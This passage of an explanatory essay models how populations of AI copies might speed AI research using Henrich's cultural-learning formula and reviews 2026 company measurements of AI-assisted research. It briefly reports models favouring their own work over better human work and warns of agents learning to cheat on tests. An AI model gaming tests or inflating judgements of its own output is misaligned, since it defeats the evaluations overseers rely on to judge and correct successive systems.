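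Agüera y Arcas also seems to expect rapid change. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes him as warning that democracies, economies and legal systems are not ready for how fast AI is advancing. Earlier social transitions were slow partly because every participant was human and needed years to learn. The social thesis describes who would take part in an intelligence explosion but does not specify how fast it would happen.

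### Henrich's formula with AI learners

Henrich's model offers a way to estimate how much AI copies could change the pace. He designed it for human groups, so what follows is a new calculation with his formula and not a result he published. In each generation, a group's average skill changes by:

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here a is the typical shortfall in copying the expert, b measures how much learners' results vary, and N is the number of learners. In the net-maker example, a was 8 points and b was 1 point.

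**More learners.** Multiplying the number of learners, N, by 1,000 adds about 6.9b to the gain per generation. A group of 4,000 net-makers gains 0.87 points per generation, and a group of 4 million gains 7.78, about nine times as much. Another thousandfold increase would add only another 6.9 points.

**Exact copying.** Software can copy a file without error, so an AI learner can start from the expert's own version and discard any change that makes it worse. If this reduces a to zero, 1,000 learners gain about 7.5 points per generation, whereas 1,000 human net-makers lose about 0.5. In this example, exact copying adds more points per generation than a thousandfold increase in population would.

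Without variation, when a and b are both zero, the group gains nothing, however large it is. A million copies that make 1,000 different attempts between them count as roughly 1,000 learners.

If a generation lasts a month instead of 25 years, the group improves 300 times as fast. Four million learners with monthly generations would improve about 2,700 times as fast as 4,000 people with 25-year generations, mostly because of the shorter generations.

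Even that would be steady progress. An explosion requires each round to speed up the next. Suppose the first round takes a month and every later round takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds ten months, so an unlimited number of rounds would fit into that time. No real system can do this. Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar pattern called hyperbolic growth, and note that in finite systems some obstacle usually flattens the curve into an S shape long before it becomes infinite. They add that nobody knows where the curve would flatten in automated AI research.

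The model becomes unreliable well before then. Its results for huge populations depend on the curve Henrich chose, which makes extraordinary successes fairly common. In his model, going from 1,000 learners to a million raises the best result by about 5.4 standard deviations. With an ordinary bell curve, it would rise by only about 1.6. The model also holds the parameter *a* constant, although research may get harder as it advances. On the other hand, it leaves out the benefit of combining ideas. The figure of 2,700 therefore shows how the parts of the formula interact, but it is not a forecast.

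### When AI use makes results more alike

People who rely on AI may copy more accurately but also become more alike. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends Henrich's model to examine how this could affect human culture. It compares people who ask AI for advice but do most of the work themselves with people who let AI do most of it. The main comparison assumes that advice reduces a by 20% and b by 5%, while letting AI do most of the work halves both.

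The table applies those percentages to the net-makers, in points per generation. The example is not in the paper, but it shows how the model works.

| | Average shortfall from the expert | Gain with 4,000 learners | Gain with four million learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.42 | 0.87 | 7.78 |
| AI gives advice | 5.85 | 2.03 | 8.59 |
| AI does most of the work | 3.71 | 0.44 | 3.89 |

Each person comes closest to the expert by letting AI do the work. But if everyone does so, the group improves only half as fast as it would without AI, because it produces fewer exceptional results for others to copy. In the simulations, groups that let AI do the work led at first, but groups that used it for advice overtook them after 18 generations. Zhong and colleagues found that the loss was greater in larger populations, as it is in the table.

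People in the model tend to copy the AI habits of more skilled people. In a well-mixed population, letting AI do the work always eventually replaced using it for advice. Using AI for advice could survive only when strong boundaries separated groups, so that groups with more variety could outcompete the others. Like AI tools, useful practices cross such boundaries easily, which is why Morin doubts that this kind of group selection was common in human history.

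The percentages are assumptions, and the AI in the model never improves. The result still matters for AI research, because human researchers who take their ideas from the same few AI models, or a large population of agents that all run on one model, could lose variety in this way.

### Measurements inside AI companies

If the bottleneck claim is right, help from AI should hardly change the pace of research. The companies began to publish relevant figures in 2026.

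Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate weights each task by how long it would take a person. It relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution.

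If the 26% of tasks that Claude led took no time, and everything else took as long as before, the company would get through its work only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with tasks that it doesn't lead.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, looked at results instead. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In August, Anthropic had described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

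OpenAI measured how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Human time the task would take | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents could explain the rise, but so could researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also depended heavily on the task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

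OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the agents as producing more than three days of research output for every human day, but the report measured running time, and an agent can run all day without producing anything of value.

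### Who has the ideas

The same report shows that agents did very little high-level planning and needed supervision. In the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report still complained about agents' judgement. Asked about a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights about the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep having the better ideas.

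Anthropic has tested one part of research judgement by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A good research project requires many such choices in a row, so even a low error rate can matter.

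The research group Epoch AI gave models its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered tests of newer models. None of the six models reached the standard for employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and to settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

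These results count against a strong version of the bottleneck claim, because AI that falls short of a good employee has probably already made research noticeably faster at one leading company. But this could be a one-time gain from AI taking over the tasks that suit it best. In an explosion, the speed-up would keep growing as each model contributed more to the next, and the published figures cover too short a period to show that.

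### Choosing what to build on

A population of AI researchers has to recognise which of its results are good. In Henrich's model, everyone can identify the best expert. If the four million net-makers instead relied on a poor test and copied someone with only half the best expert's lead, their gain would fall from 7.78 points per generation to 0.18, and they would improve more slowly than 4,000 people who choose well.

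Genewein and colleagues call the equivalent difficulty in AI the evaluation problem, and warn that it could cause self-improvement to stall or go wrong. Developers need a fast, detailed test of general ability that still works when a system outperforms people at the task, but nobody has one. Models that prefer their own work would judge their successors poorly, and agents that learn to cheat on tests would make evaluation even harder.

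Mathematics should be the easiest research to check, because computers can verify many proofs, but mistakes still get through. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, together with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that a surge in AI research could create a similar checking burden. OpenAI found these errors within a day, but an error in the design of a new model might not be noticed until after an expensive training run, or until the model is in use.

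### Waiting for experiments

Genewein and colleagues expect the wait for experimental results to limit even AI researchers that work at superhuman speed, especially when the work involves physical processes such as making chips. In its September report, OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thinks computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

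A November survey by the company suggests that computing power is already scarce. Among the 101 people surveyed, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents, but only 30% of their team's computing power. The question was hypothetical, though, and people may be more willing to give up colleagues in a survey than in practice.

The other finding comes from August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training workloads the company analysed, computing power for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

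Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of progress in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But they estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, better algorithms and greater spending, grows about tenfold each year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year.

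The team acknowledges that this estimate includes money spent on extra hardware. If spending stayed the same, the 4.5-fold annual fall in costs would allow 18 times as many AI researchers after about two years, which is still far faster than universities could train people. But the reply accounts only for the computing those researchers need to think. They would also want to run more experiments, which would compete with their thinking for the same chips.

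### Similar minds

Extra researchers also need to try different things. According to Genewein and colleagues, groups of people do well partly because their members specialise. In today's groups of AI agents, the specialists are often the same model given different instructions, and much of the gain comes from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such a group can match a group of human specialists.

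The evidence is mixed on whether copies of the same model can produce varied ideas. Group-Evolving Agents did better when agents that used the same models shared their discoveries, so different histories can create some useful variety. The debates inside reasoning models suggest that one model can also take several points of view. But Epoch AI's finding that models reuse existing ideas suggests that copies may explore less widely than one would expect from their number. Developers can try to correct this by training models differently or by keeping groups of agents apart for a while, as Derex and Boyd did with their players.

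Similarity between copies of a model matters more when failed attempts use more resources. When a proof checker can reject bad attempts with little compute, it is enough for one copy in a million to try something unusual that works. In AI research, an unusual idea may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works. Developers can do only a few such runs, so they have to rely on the models' judgement about which ideas to test, and copies of one model are likely to overlook the same ideas.
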